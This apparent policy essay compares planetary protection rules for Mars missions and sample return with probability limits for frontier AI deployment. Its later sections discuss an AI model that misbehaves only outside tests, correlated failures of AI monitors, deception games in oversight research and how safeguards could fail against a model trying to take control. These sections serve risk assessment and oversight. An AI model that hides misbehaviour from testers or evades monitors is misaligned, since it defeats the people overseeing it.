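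In a second study for ESA in 2025, reviewers re-examined the rule and recommended against relaxing it (Stoll, 2026, *2025 ESF MSR study*). They did so even though they thought living organisms were less likely in Perseverance's samples than in material from deeper underground, because the rover drills only about 7 cm down and cosmic radiation reaches that depth. They qualified an earlier assurance that microbes from extreme environments do not cause disease, since some might infect people with weak immune systems. They also warned that the public might accept less risk after recent pandemics.

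### Showing that a design meets the limit

Testing alone cannot establish a probability this small. Engineers would need about three million capsule drops without a break to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. Instead, they list the ways material could escape, estimate the probability of each from tests and models, and add up the results. The main routes are a break-up in the atmosphere, dust left on the outside, damage on landing, and a leak during transport or in the laboratory. Tiny meteoroids could also puncture the containers in space.

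Overlooking failures that share a cause is the most dangerous mistake in such a calculation. Suppose each of two nested containers has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million, which is exactly the limit. But if 1% of the first container's failures come from something that also breaks the second, the chance is about 11 in a million.

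NASA's Genesis mission suffered this kind of failure on 8 September 2004. Its capsule was returning to Earth with atoms from the solar wind, the stream of particles that flows from the Sun. A helicopter was waiting to catch the capsule as it descended by parachute, but no parachute opened, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at about 310 km/h. The impact broke open the sample container and shattered many of the collecting plates.

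Investigators found that the switches meant to detect the capsule slowing down were installed backwards, as the design drawings specified. The backup switches had the same fault, so they gave no protection. A planned centrifuge test would probably have revealed the fault, but the engineers dropped the test, partly because they thought the design came from an earlier, proven capsule.

Seven capsules brought samples back from beyond Earth orbit between 2004 and 2024, and only Genesis crashed. Its solar wind samples posed no infection risk, and scientists recovered much of what they wanted from the fragments. The same crash with Martian soil could have broken the rule against a destructive impact. Another capsule came close to crashing in 2023, when a wiring error kept OSIRIS-REx's first parachute from working as planned, but the main parachute opened and the capsule landed safely.

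Seven flights are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they give no reason to think parachutes fail as rarely as once in a million landings. If a parachute had a one in ten chance of failing, the containers could break in no more than one in 100,000 of the resulting crashes to keep the overall risk at one in a million. NASA's designers therefore left out the parachute and planned for a hard landing every time. Neither the parachute nor the switches can then cause a failure, but the capsule must still enter the atmosphere the right way round and keep its heat shield intact.

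Leak sensors are of limited help. The European Science Foundation noted that sensors are often less reliable than the equipment they monitor, and that during entry there would be almost no time to tell a leak from a false alarm. They are most useful before the capsule separates, when controllers can still abandon the sample.

### Declaring a sample safe

Once the capsule is in the laboratory, scientists have to decide when they can let material out. A COSPAR working group led by Gerhard Kminek published a framework for this in 2022. The group concluded that nobody could predict what an unknown organism would do to Earth's ecosystems, since biologists often cannot predict this even for familiar species. It narrowed the question to whether scientists could rule out Martian life in the samples. They would assume that life was present and look for evidence against it. If they could not rule it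 out, the samples would stay in containment while experts reviewed what to do.

Tests destroy material, so scientists can examine only part of a sample. If they use a tenth of it and all the microbes are in a single clump, they have a 90% chance of missing them. With ten clumps scattered at random, the chance of missing them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It falls below 1% with 44 or more clumps.

A clean result can therefore change the odds very little. Suppose scientists initially think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the sample contains one clump of microbes. If they test a tenth of it and find nothing, the probability falls only to about nine in 10,000. They can learn more by testing the grains most likely to shelter life, but this requires guessing where Martian organisms would live.

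The tests might also fail to recognise an organism. As with swabs from a spacecraft, a culture plate on which nothing grows does not prove that the sample is lifeless. Chemical tests and microscopes can reveal cells that do not grow in culture, although Martian cells might lack the molecules the chemical tests look for. The *Mars Sample Return Sample Receiving Project Measurement Definition Team Final Report* (2025) proposed a set of measurements intended to serve both science and safety.

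COSPAR warns that a false positive could keep harmless samples locked away and lead to needlessly strict rules for every later mission. Suppose the same one in 1,000 chance of life applies, and the tests detect life 80% of the time when it is present but give a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. More than 98% of alarms would then be false. One likely cause is Earth microbes carried to Mars on the drill, so landers that collect samples for return must meet the strict Category IVb standard.

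A false negative could be worse, because scientists would then deliberately release a sample without knowing it contained life. In the example with one clump, the chance of this would be about 900 times the limit for an accidental leak. The sample would go to other laboratories, not into the wild, and the organisms might be harmless. But a very strict limit on leaks achieves little if scientists later release samples on weak evidence.

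Sterilising part of a sample would let outside scientists study it without waiting for this judgement. Heat or radiation would damage some of the organic compounds they want to measure, but most geological work could continue. The European Science Foundation thought a treatment harsh enough to break the strong chemical bonds within molecules would kill any Martian organism, but warned that sterilisation would be harder to guarantee if that life had an unfamiliar chemistry.

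### Whether to bring samples to Earth at all

In late 2022, NASA asked for comments on its draft environmental impact statement and received nearly 75, which David's *Wait a Minute!* summarises. Many people wanted scientists to study the samples on Mars first. Others suggested a laboratory off the Earth, perhaps on the International Space Station. One commenter compared confidence in the containment system with the belief that the Titanic could not sink, and added that the Titanic at least had lifeboats. Supporters replied that the samples could cause harm only if they contained a dangerous organism that could affect life on Earth and got through every barrier. They also said that a makeshift laboratory in space would defeat the purpose of the mission.

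Robert Walker, a persistent critic, argued in *So many serious mistakes in NASA's environmental impact statement* that NASA had ignored the foundation's 2012 study. He pointed out that even the best air filters let some particles through, and that the standard test goes down only to 0.12 micrometres. The test's cutoff is the weaker objection, because particles of about that size are the hardest for such filters to catch, and smaller ones tend to drift into the fibres and stick. The leakage is a stronger objection. A filter that stops 99.999995% of particles lets through one in 20 million, so by itself it would meet the limit only if no more than about 20 particles ever reached the filter.

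In comments on David's article, Walker proposed sterilising the samples with radiation before they reached Earth. Any unsterilised material would go to an uncrewed satellite far above the Earth, where scientists would study it by remote control. Both measures would greatly reduce the danger of a leak. By Walker's estimate, however, the radiation would destroy all but a thousandth of the amino acids, which are among the compounds most needed in a search for ancient life. The satellite would also have far fewer instruments than laboratories on Earth, and scientists could not easily add a new one after an unexpected result. A crewed space station seems a worse choice, because the crew could carry contamination to Earth when they returned.

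Others think these precautions are unnecessary because Martian meteorites already reach Earth. NASA used this argument in its draft, although the National Academies had rejected it in 2009. Walker argued that a rock must survive a violent impact to leave Mars. Soft sediment and loose dust might not, so meteorites provide little evidence about organisms that live only in those materials. Walker compared such organisms with didymo, an alga that has invaded rivers in New Zealand but cannot travel between lakes there without human help.

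NASA's main reply was that the environmental effects would not be significant, because the samples were unlikely to be released and unlikely to be harmful. The design and the shallow drilling support this reply better than the meteorites do. The US Environmental Protection Agency found no significant concerns but noted that NASA was still studying how the capsule might break up and how to recover the fragments. NASA issued its final statement in June 2023 and approved the plan on 3 November. According to NASA's *NEPA* page, named after the US environmental law, NASA postponed the detailed review of the laboratory and of transport from the landing site. That would have allowed NASA to commit to the flights before settling where the samples would go, which is uncomfortably similar to Apollo, whose laboratory was late.

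The European Science Foundation considered a rule forbidding any activity whose safety its proponents could not demonstrate. This would have prevented the mission, since nobody can prove that a Martian sample is harmless before examining it. The foundation instead recommended using the best available technology and meeting a fixed limit, even if engineers had to invent something new to do so. This compromise is reasonable if the samples are valuable enough to justify a small risk, but that is not a question engineers can settle through design.

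### The NASA-European programme and Tianwen-3

Costs and delays have since stopped the NASA-European plan. NASA paused some of the work in late 2023 after an independent review and began looking for cheaper designs. The White House budget office tried to cancel the mission in its proposals for 2026 and 2027, though some of the money was later restored, according to *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting* (Cowing, 2026). In October 2026 NASA had still not revealed a new plan, but its planetary protection engineers had begun rewriting their requirements to apply to any design. A future mission would have to limit the dust on its hardware, seal Martian material inside several containers, confirm by radio that the sealing had worked, and keep dirty equipment away from Earth for more than a century.

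China may therefore bring back the first samples. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 in late 2028 and return at least 500 grams in about 2031. Its planners have said they will follow international planetary protection rules and keep the samples in a dedicated laboratory until tests show they are safe. They have published much less than NASA and ESA about how the containment will work.

Tianwen-3 is also meant to drill about two metres down, where the ground gives much better protection from radiation. This makes the mission better suited to finding life, but it also means that one of the main reasons for thinking Perseverance's samples are harmless applies less to Tianwen-3's. Strong containment is therefore easier to justify for the Chinese samples than for the American ones.

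## Deciding who may approve, refuse and change the rules

No international body can stop Tianwen-3, or any other mission, on planetary protection grounds. The Outer Space Treaty binds the states that have joined it, but each can choose its own measures, and COSPAR's guidance is voluntary. According to the National Academies, every spacefaring country had nonetheless said by 2018 that it would follow the guidance. NASA also requires foreign agencies that use its equipment to follow it.

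The guidance becomes binding when a national agency writes it into its procedures or contracts. NASA employees, for example, must follow the agency's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021). So in practice, the power to refuse a government mission lies mostly inside the agency that wants to fly it.

### What NASA's planetary protection officer can block

Until 2017, NASA's planetary protection officer belonged to the directorate that runs the agency's science missions and, under NASA policy, acted as the delegate of the directorate's head. The person checking whether a Mars lander was clean enough therefore answered to the person responsible for getting it to Mars. NASA then moved the office to its safety organisation and made the officer a "technical authority", a reviewer who reports outside the project's chain of command.

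Seasly (2022), in *NASA’s Revised Planetary Protection Policy and Implementation*, explains how decisions have worked since NASA rewrote its procedures in 2021:

1. The project manager asks for a mission category.
2. The head of the directorate responsible for the mission assigns one.
3. For missions with little biological risk, the planetary protection officer must agree. For riskier ones, the agency's chief of safety must agree, on the officer's recommendation.
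4. The team submits its plans and reports for the same kind of agreement, and the officer oversees independent checks of the work.

The officer can delay a mission by refusing to agree, but has no final veto. On the riskiest missions, the officer only advises the safety chief. Projects can ask for relief from a requirement, and disputes unresolved at lower levels can go to NASA's Administrator. The move in 2017 gave the officer a superior whose main job is safety, but the directorate that wants to fly still decides first how dangerous its mission is.

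The officer also has to find out about a problem in time, and did not in the case of Curiosity's drill bits. Under the 2021 procedures, safety staff within each project are supposed to advise the team when to notify the officer.

NASA's Administrator can change the rules as well as settle disputes about them. In the directive that Cowing reprinted, the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed NASA's starting point immediately and told the officer to lead an assessment of the requirements afterwards. The officer could recommend how to carry out the new approach, but Isaacman adopted it before the officer had reported.

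### When the White House must approve

Under PD/NSC-25, a presidential directive of 1977, NASA must send the White House's science office a detailed evaluation of some experiments and obtain White House approval before going ahead. The directive covers experiments that could reasonably be expected to lead people to allege major and lasting effects on the environment. Bringing unsterilised soil back from Mars qualifies, since members of the public have already made such allegations. Because the test is whether people are likely to object, NASA cannot avoid this review by calculating a very low probability of harm.

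A separate presidential memorandum of 2019 covers spacecraft that carry nuclear material, such as the plutonium that powers Curiosity. The President must approve a government launch in some cases, including when there is at least a one in a million chance of an accident exposing any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. This rule does not cover microbes, and NASA itself can normally approve the planetary protection measures for an outbound mission.

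### Beresheet and private missions

On 11 April 2019 Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon. That August the public learned that it had carried thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years while dormant. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that sends archives of human knowledge into space, had put them aboard. Beresheet had launched from Florida on a SpaceX rocket, which needed a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

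The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, part of a 2020 comparison of two earlier reviews, reports that the payload's owner allegedly did not tell the launch provider about the biological material. NASA's guidance required applicants to disclose such material to the FAA during licensing. The tardigrades probably did little harm, because they cannot grow or multiply on the Moon. But a company could conceal something the same way on a Mars lander, where it might matter much more.

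A NASA review board recommended that the government respond to such breaches with sanctions that "hold the root perpetrator accountable" instead of adding checks for everyone. The National Academies asked which legal requirement the owner had broken and what penalty the government could impose, since neither was clear. Punishment is a reasonable response to an undeclared box on the Moon, but on Mars it would come too late, because a fine would not remove microbes from underground water.

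The FAA licenses launches and re-entries and reviews what a rocket carries. In 2019 one of its representatives told the National Academies that this gave the agency enough authority to judge planetary protection. But the FAA can reject NASA's advice, so a company cannot be sure which standard it will have to meet. NASA is not a regulator and can impose its rules on companies only through contracts or other agreements.

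US law is less clear about what happens between launch and re-entry. The National Academies' *The Private Sector and Planetary Protection Policy Development*, a chapter of their 2018 review, found that no federal agency had authority to supervise private activities during that period, although the treaty requires continuing supervision. If a company got a licence to land a rover on a dry plain and later decided to drive it to a damp slope, no US agency would clearly have the power to stop it.

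In February 2018 SpaceX launched a Tesla car into an orbit that crosses that of Mars, so the problem was no longer hypothetical. It emerged only later that the company, the FAA and NASA had held formal but limited consultations about contamination. In 2016 the White House's science office had proposed that the Department of Transportation authorise such missions. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2018 that would have given this role to the Department of Commerce, but the Senate did not act on the bill. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise missions that existing rules do not clearly cover.

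Britain has a clearer route to approval. According to the UK Space Agency's *UK Launches Planetary Protection Technical Framework* (2025), anyone seeking an operator licence for a mission that interacts with another world should use the new framework alongside existing law. The Civil Aviation Authority is the regulator. A panel drawn from government, the regulator, universities and industry can advise it on a mission's category and requirements.

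Under this arrangement, companies know whom to ask and the regulator can consult specialists. But the panel bases its advice on the applicant's own assessment of the mission, so the British system could also miss a payload that nobody declared. The government wants the framework to help the industry grow, which gives it a reason to keep the requirements light.

### How COSPAR changes its policy

Changes to COSPAR's policy usually begin with a study by outside scientists or a proposal from an agency. Researchers publish the evidence in peer-reviewed journals, and COSPAR's panel discusses what to change. Cowing reports that the panel consulted for a year on the 2026 Mars update and held workshops and sessions at COSPAR's assembly in Florence before endorsing a text for COSPAR's Bureau to approve.

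The panel also includes people from the agencies whose missions the policy covers. Its members include Elaine Seasly, a former deputy planetary protection officer at NASA, and Silvio Sinibaldi of ESA, who both helped write *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the panel's work. Since 2018 the panel has also invited companies to its meetings. Companies could already join COSPAR on the same terms as scientists, but few had a reason to, and only nine were registered as supporters by August 2017.

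### The 2018 review and the 2019 board

Two American reviews examined whether this system could handle private missions and astronauts on Mars. According to Astrobiology (2018), the National Academies' 2018 review found the process for developing policy inadequate for increasingly complex missions and called for a strategic plan.

The following year NASA's science directorate set up an independent review board under Alan Stern, a planetary scientist who had once run the directorate. The idea came from an industry-oriented committee of NASA's advisory council, according to *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines*. The National Academies' *Establishment of the PPIRB* lists 11 members besides a NASA review manager. Four came from SpaceX, Blue Origin, Lockheed Martin and the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry association. Stern notes in *NASA Planetary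 Protection Independent Review Board (PPIRB) & Report* that members did not have to reach a consensus and that NASA reviewed the report before its release.

The two groups agreed about a good deal. Both wanted the same standards for government and private missions, more frequent reviews, a permanent advisory body and new rules for astronauts. Both supported moving the planetary protection office to the safety organisation. Their main differences were these:

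| Issue | National Academies, 2018 | Stern's board, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| International forum | Strengthen COSPAR | Use the UN's committee on outer space |
| Private missions | The treaty clearly requires governments to supervise them | Experts disagree about when and how the treaty applies to them |
| Gap in US law | Congress should give a suitable agency authority | NASA should help to identify a suitable agency |
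| Sorting worlds | Not considered | Classify parts of Mars and the Moon separately |
| Martian meteorites | Not considered | They can inform the handling of samples |

The National Academies compared the two in 2020 and sided mostly with its own earlier review. It pointed out that Stern's board had given no analysis to support moving authority from COSPAR to the UN committee, which had endorsed COSPAR as the right authority in 2017. It also rejected the argument from meteorites. But it welcomed the proposal to reconsider how the rules classify different parts of a world, and in 2021 COSPAR began classifying parts of the Moon separately.

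The board's membership is a reason to examine its recommendations carefully, but not to dismiss them. Companies know what a rule costs and whether they can follow it, but they also benefit from lighter rules. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation's *CSF Applauds NASA’s Planetary Protection Independent Review Board Report* praised the recommendations for making it easier for new companies to take part. Still, the whole board accepted that missions to places where life is most plausible must build in protection against contamination.

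### Should the agencies that fly set the limits?

Defenders of the system think it adapts to evidence, as a scientific policy should. For example, COSPAR has relaxed its rules for most of the Moon but not its limits for Mars, where the new evidence was too limited. Agencies also employ many of the people who understand spacecraft and sterilisation. And since COSPAR cannot compel anyone, agencies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

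Critics argue that an organisation with a launch date should not decide how much risk is acceptable. The National Academies found that practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines were based on NASA's science and policy. The 1969 limit followed one that NASA had recently adopted, and NASA proposed the categories that COSPAR accepted in 1984. NASA's veto over the regulators of the Apollo quarantine showed how letting such an organisation decide can go wrong.

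An episode from 2006 supports both sides. A National Research Council committee advised treating all of Mars as a Special Region until scientists could tell which parts were not. This would have undone the lighter rules COSPAR had adopted for ordinary landers in 1994. NASA and COSPAR instead defined Special Regions more precisely. A critic could say that they avoided the expensive option. But American and European scientific bodies later reviewed the work on the definition, and a rule that treated every dry plain as habitable would have been hard to defend.

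Adapting the rules to evidence also requires someone to pay for the research. NASA funded an average of only two or three planetary protection research grants a year between 2005 and 2019. The National Academies thought this was inadequate, at less than a tenth of one per cent of a programme worth several billion dollars a year. NASA has therefore largely controlled how fast the rules could improve. The shortage of research does not always favour the agency, because missing evidence can keep a strict rule in place as easily as a lax one.

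The rules have mostly followed the evidence, and NASA has strongly influenced when they were reopened. In September 2026, COSPAR's panel endorsed a new option after consulting, whereas Isaacman adopted a new baseline before the assessment. That baseline could still prove sound, but finishing the assessment first would be safer when the risk is irreversible. A reviewer outside NASA with the power to refuse approval would be most valuable for missions that drill into wet places or bring back samples.

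### Regulation between planets

Two legal scholars, Wiener and Hamilton, have proposed creating institutions to regulate "interplanetary" risks, including contamination and asteroid impacts. They argue that national rules leave too many gaps, because one careless country or company could spoil a world for everyone, while each bears the cost of its own precautions. Penalties and lawsuits cannot fill those gaps, since a large enough catastrophe would destroy the courts they depend on. Wiener and Hamilton therefore want regulators to act before harm occurs and to revise the rules as they learn.

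They would also have regulators weigh risks against each other. For example, a settlement on Mars might help humanity survive a disaster on Earth, but it would bring microbes that no one could remove. Existing law also has gaps that better national enforcement would not close. The treaty mentions extraterrestrial matter brought to Earth, but it is unclear whether this covers an Earth microbe that changes in space and then returns.

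The proposal identifies real problems but does not explain how the new institutions would gain authority over governments that have never given COSPAR any. Some companies may resist even the existing law. SpaceX's terms for its Starlink internet service include the claim that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities", although the treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. Wiener and Hamilton expect institutions to develop gradually, so closing the gaps in national licensing would be a practical first step.

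### Wilderness or construction site

What a regulator should approve depends partly on what people think other worlds are for. In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, Likavčan (2025) contrasts two views. One is that other planets are a wilderness that people should leave alone. The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, for example, argues that people should cause no physical or biological harm to any planetary body. The other view, which Likavčan prefers, is that the Solar System is more like a construction site, where matter has always moved between worlds and human activity continues a process that produced the planets and life.

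Likavčan's evidence includes Martian meteorites found on Earth and amino acids in samples from the asteroid Bennu. It shows that planets are not isolated from one another, but not that another transfer would be harmless, just as the natural spread of seeds does not show that every introduced plant is safe.

The construction-site view still allows strict protection. Likavčan treats conservation as a form of construction, since people make and maintain nature reserves through laws and wardens. Samples from Mars would still need careful containment, but Likavčan would replace absolute prohibitions with an assessment of the risks and benefits of each mission and destination.

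COSPAR already works much like this, since its policy protects opportunities for research and does not forbid all contamination. The wilderness view would leave a regulator little to decide, because any harmful contamination would be wrong. A regulator that weighs risks and benefits has much more discretion, which strengthens the case for keeping it separate from the organisation that wants to fly the mission.

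## Setting and estimating a probability limit for AI deployments

Governments could limit the probability that an AI deployment ends in catastrophe, much as COSPAR limits the probability that a mission contaminates Mars. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of such limits already used in other dangerous industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. British regulators consider the risk from a nuclear plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying from it each year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

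Koessler and colleagues want similar limits for AI, but they don't think a risk estimate alone should determine whether a developer may release a model. Testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. The group would therefore keep capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which developers add safeguards, and use a probability limit to help decide where to set those thresholds. A developer whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Ideally regulators would set the limit, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

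### Numbers and words in current rules

Some AI rules contain numbers, but none of those in the table limits the probability of a catastrophe.

| Rule | Number | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Computing used to train a model, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | How bad an event must be to count as catastrophic |
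| EU code of practice | None | Levels of capability that each developer defines for itself |
| Meta's safety framework | None | How far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's frameworks | No probability limit | Abilities that call for stronger safeguards |

The wording from Meta's framework appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues) still described developers' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. "Meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon is a real danger, but two assessors could disagree about whether a particular model provides that uplift.

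The EU code comes closest to making developers say how much risk they accept. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission offers it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to define measurable levels of capability and explain why those levels keep the risk acceptable. The developer may also use risk estimates. It must leave a safety margin for abilities its tests missed, later improvements and safeguards that people get round. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

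CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the code, developers choose their own tolerance for risk but must fix it in advance. This makes it harder to change the tolerance when a release is due. Two developers could still follow the code while accepting very different levels of risk.

### How strict one in 10,000 would be

The limits for Mars protect an opportunity for research. If an AI takeover would kill everyone, a one in 10,000 chance of takeover amounts to 800,000 expected deaths for each deployment. If governments instead applied COSPAR's 1969 total of one in 1,000 to all AI deployments over five years, each person on Earth would face about a one in 5,000 chance of dying in a takeover each year. That is twice the level British regulators consider unacceptable from a nuclear plant. To reach the level they consider broadly acceptable, the five-year total would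 have to be about one in 200,000.

Some regulators set stricter limits as the possible death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extending that rule to the whole human population would allow a yearly chance of killing everyone of less than one in 10 billion trillion, which no analysis could demonstrate. A regulator could also defend a looser limit than the British one, because AI might save many lives. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify more risk.

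The limit should also apply to the combined risk from every route to the same disaster. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If an AI developer could apply a limit of one in 10,000 separately to each of ten ways of losing control, it could accept a total risk of one in 1,000.

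### Sharing a total among developers

Suppose five developers each make four major deployments a year for five years, for a total of 100. Under the formula planners use for Mars missions, each deployment could have at most about a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe if the total chance is to stay below one in 1,000. If each deployment's chance were one in 10,000, the total would be about one in 100. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Fifteen companies deploying at the same rate would make 300 deployments, which would lower the limit for each to about one in 300,000.

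Equal shares would be wasteful, because a small update is usually much safer than a new model with far greater abilities. If 90 of the 100 deployments each had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, they would use up only 9% of the total. The other ten could then each have a chance of about one in 11,000. But unequal shares would give developers a reason to describe a major deployment as a minor one. Whoever ran the budget would also have to count internal deployments.

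COSPAR could divide its total probability limit among countries because only a few of them flew to other planets. No organisation has similar authority over AI. A national regulator could divide a total among companies in its own country but could not bind their foreign competitors. The companies could negotiate shares among themselves, but each would benefit from a larger share. An international body could in principle cover everyone, if governments agreed to create it and to let inspectors see the evidence behind each estimate. It would also need to forecast the number of deployments, which COSPAR did badly for missions.

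Competition also affects how much risk a developer attributes to its own model. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the risk that AI adds. Estimates of that added risk depend on which other AI systems the developer assumes will be available, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use inconsistent baselines. If every developer assumes that a competitor will soon release something similar, each can conclude that its own model adds almost nothing, while the total risk grows with every release.

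American critics of sterilisation made much the same argument about Soviet landers in 1967. Sagan's reply about lighted matches in a dry forest also applies to AI, because the competitor's model might turn out to be harmless. A shared risk budget avoids the problem if it counts the risk that each deployment would create by itself.

### A chain of events for losing control

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. One could estimate its probability the way mission planners estimate the probability of contamination, by multiplying the chances of each step. The values here are invented.

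| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to take control | 0.5 | Tests of hacking, planning and other abilities |
| It would try to, given an opportunity | 0.02 | Its behaviour in tests |
| People give it enough access | 0.5 | Records of its permissions and uses |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 0.02 | Practice attacks on the safeguards |
| People fail to regain control | 0.05 | Emergency exercises and expert judgement |

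The product is five in a million, or one in 200,000, which is within a share of one in 100,000. But the probability of each step has to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Safeguards might fail in 2% of practice attacks by weaker models. A model able and willing to take over would look for their weak points and choose when to act. If the safeguards and the recovery would each fail half the time against such a model, the product is about one in 800, or 250 times higher.

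Developers can best estimate a model's access to other systems, because they decide which systems it can reach and can keep records of that access. They can also measure many abilities, although a model that fails a test may succeed with better tools or instructions. They know much less about whether a model would try to take control, or whether people could recover if it did.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that numerical estimates of this risk fail at every stage. Researchers have no agreed list of the steps that would lead to loss of control, no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and no mature tests of what models are inclined to do. Cyberattacks are easier to analyse because security researchers have catalogued the steps attackers take and have decades of data. Mission planners had no past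 cases of contamination on Mars either, but they largely agreed on what would have to happen for a microbe to cause it.

### Why a model is harder to test than a microbe

A spore under an ultraviolet lamp does not behave differently because someone is watching it, but a capable AI model might.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is 95% likely to be safe, 4% likely to misbehave openly and 1% likely to misbehave only outside tests. After a million tests without misbehaviour, the developer can rule out the open kind. The chance of the hidden kind is still slightly above 1%, and another million tests would not reduce it. If the limit is one in 100,000, this chance is about 1,000 times too high, so access controls, other safeguards and the ability to recover would have to reduce the risk by that factor.

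Tests that fool the model even occasionally are therefore much more valuable than a larger number of obvious ones. If each test had an independent one in 100 chance of fooling a model of the hidden kind into misbehaving, the model would have only about a four in 100,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. A more cautious model that misbehaved only when certain the opportunity was real could still pass them all.

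Copies of a model also tend to fail together because they share parameters. Suppose three AI monitors each miss one attack in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same attack only one time in a million. If they are copies of one model and see the same information, that chance stays close to one in 100. Similarly, a million copies that have worked safely so far do not provide a million independent pieces of evidence, because a single change in the world could trigger the same hidden flaw in all of them. Models from different companies may also share flaws if the companies train them in similar ways.

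Researchers can't test the last step in the chain with an experiment, as they can test microbial growth, because they would have to let an AI system take over to find out whether people would regain control. They can test some earlier steps separately. If a model consistently fails at something it would need to do, such as keeping itself running outside the developer's computers, the chain probably breaks there. Researchers would have to repeat the test whenever the model improved or gained new tools.

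### The case for estimating anyway

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has called on researchers to calculate the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends estimating how likely each of the most promising control methods is to succeed. Its example is research at MIT on whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

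The MIT researchers had models play four games in which one side tried to deceive or outmanoeuvre the other. They used the results to estimate how often a supervisor would succeed if the side being supervised were 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91%. The estimates ranged from 9.4% in a war game to 51.7% in a debate, where guessing would succeed half the time. These failure rates are thousands of times greater than one in 10,000. But losing a game is very different from losing control of the world, and the researchers had instructed the models to deceive. The results bear mainly on the fourth step in the chain, whether safeguards would hold.

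Estimates for attacks by people are more developed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) divides an attack into steps and starts with historical data on how often each succeeds. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given test score would help an attacker. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage. A companion study did this for cyberattacks, using both human experts and language models acting as experts.

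Expert judgement has known weaknesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a recent, highly publicised failure can lead experts to overestimate how likely similar ones are. It recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's judgement and adjust it as evidence arrives. Companies may also prefer experts who give low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different steps. For a biological weapon, one expert might estimate how much AI helps an attacker acquire the organism and another how much it helps the attacker release it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) uses bands instead of exact figures and records the assumptions behind them.

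Even a poor estimate can help people choose between precautions. If a safeguard halves the chance of one step without affecting the others, it halves the total risk, whatever the other values are. Jackson and colleagues add that building the model reveals hidden assumptions and missing evidence before anyone supplies a number. People can get these benefits without knowing whether the total risk is above or below one in 100,000, which is the least reliable part of the calculation.

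### Safety cases and rules without numbers

A developer can also argue that a system is safe without calculating a probability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer might make for an AI system:

- It is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards would stop it if it tried.
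- It would not try, even if it could.
- Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The first three correspond to steps in the chain. A developer that can firmly establish one of them does not need to multiply several weak estimates, much as a single "yes" would exempt a mission under the questions proposed for icy moons in 2012. As with those questions, the danger is that one wrong answer could let a dangerous system through. Claims that a model lacks an ability are the easiest to test, but they will apply to fewer systems as models improve.

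Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases are not designed to cover every danger or to estimate how likely each one is. They see safety cases and risk estimates as complementary, with the estimates providing some of the evidence for a safety case.

Both approaches can overlook mistakes by the organisation using the model. Carlucci and colleagues examined a fictional developer whose AI agents write code for its own systems, basing the case on real developers' public documents. They looked for unclear responsibilities and for controls that might act too late, without assigning probabilities. They found that someone had stated authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody had matching authority to reduce it. They also questioned whether people could intervene in time if monitoring took 30 minutes to report a problem. Real companies may have unpublished internal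 arrangements, but an outside regulator could ask about these gaps without estimating any probabilities.

A probability limit is therefore more useful as a design target than as a test that a developer must pass before release. A regulator could require numerical estimates for access and safeguards where evidence exists, and also require protections that would still work if the estimate of the model's intentions were wrong.

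### How experts' estimates of catastrophe compare

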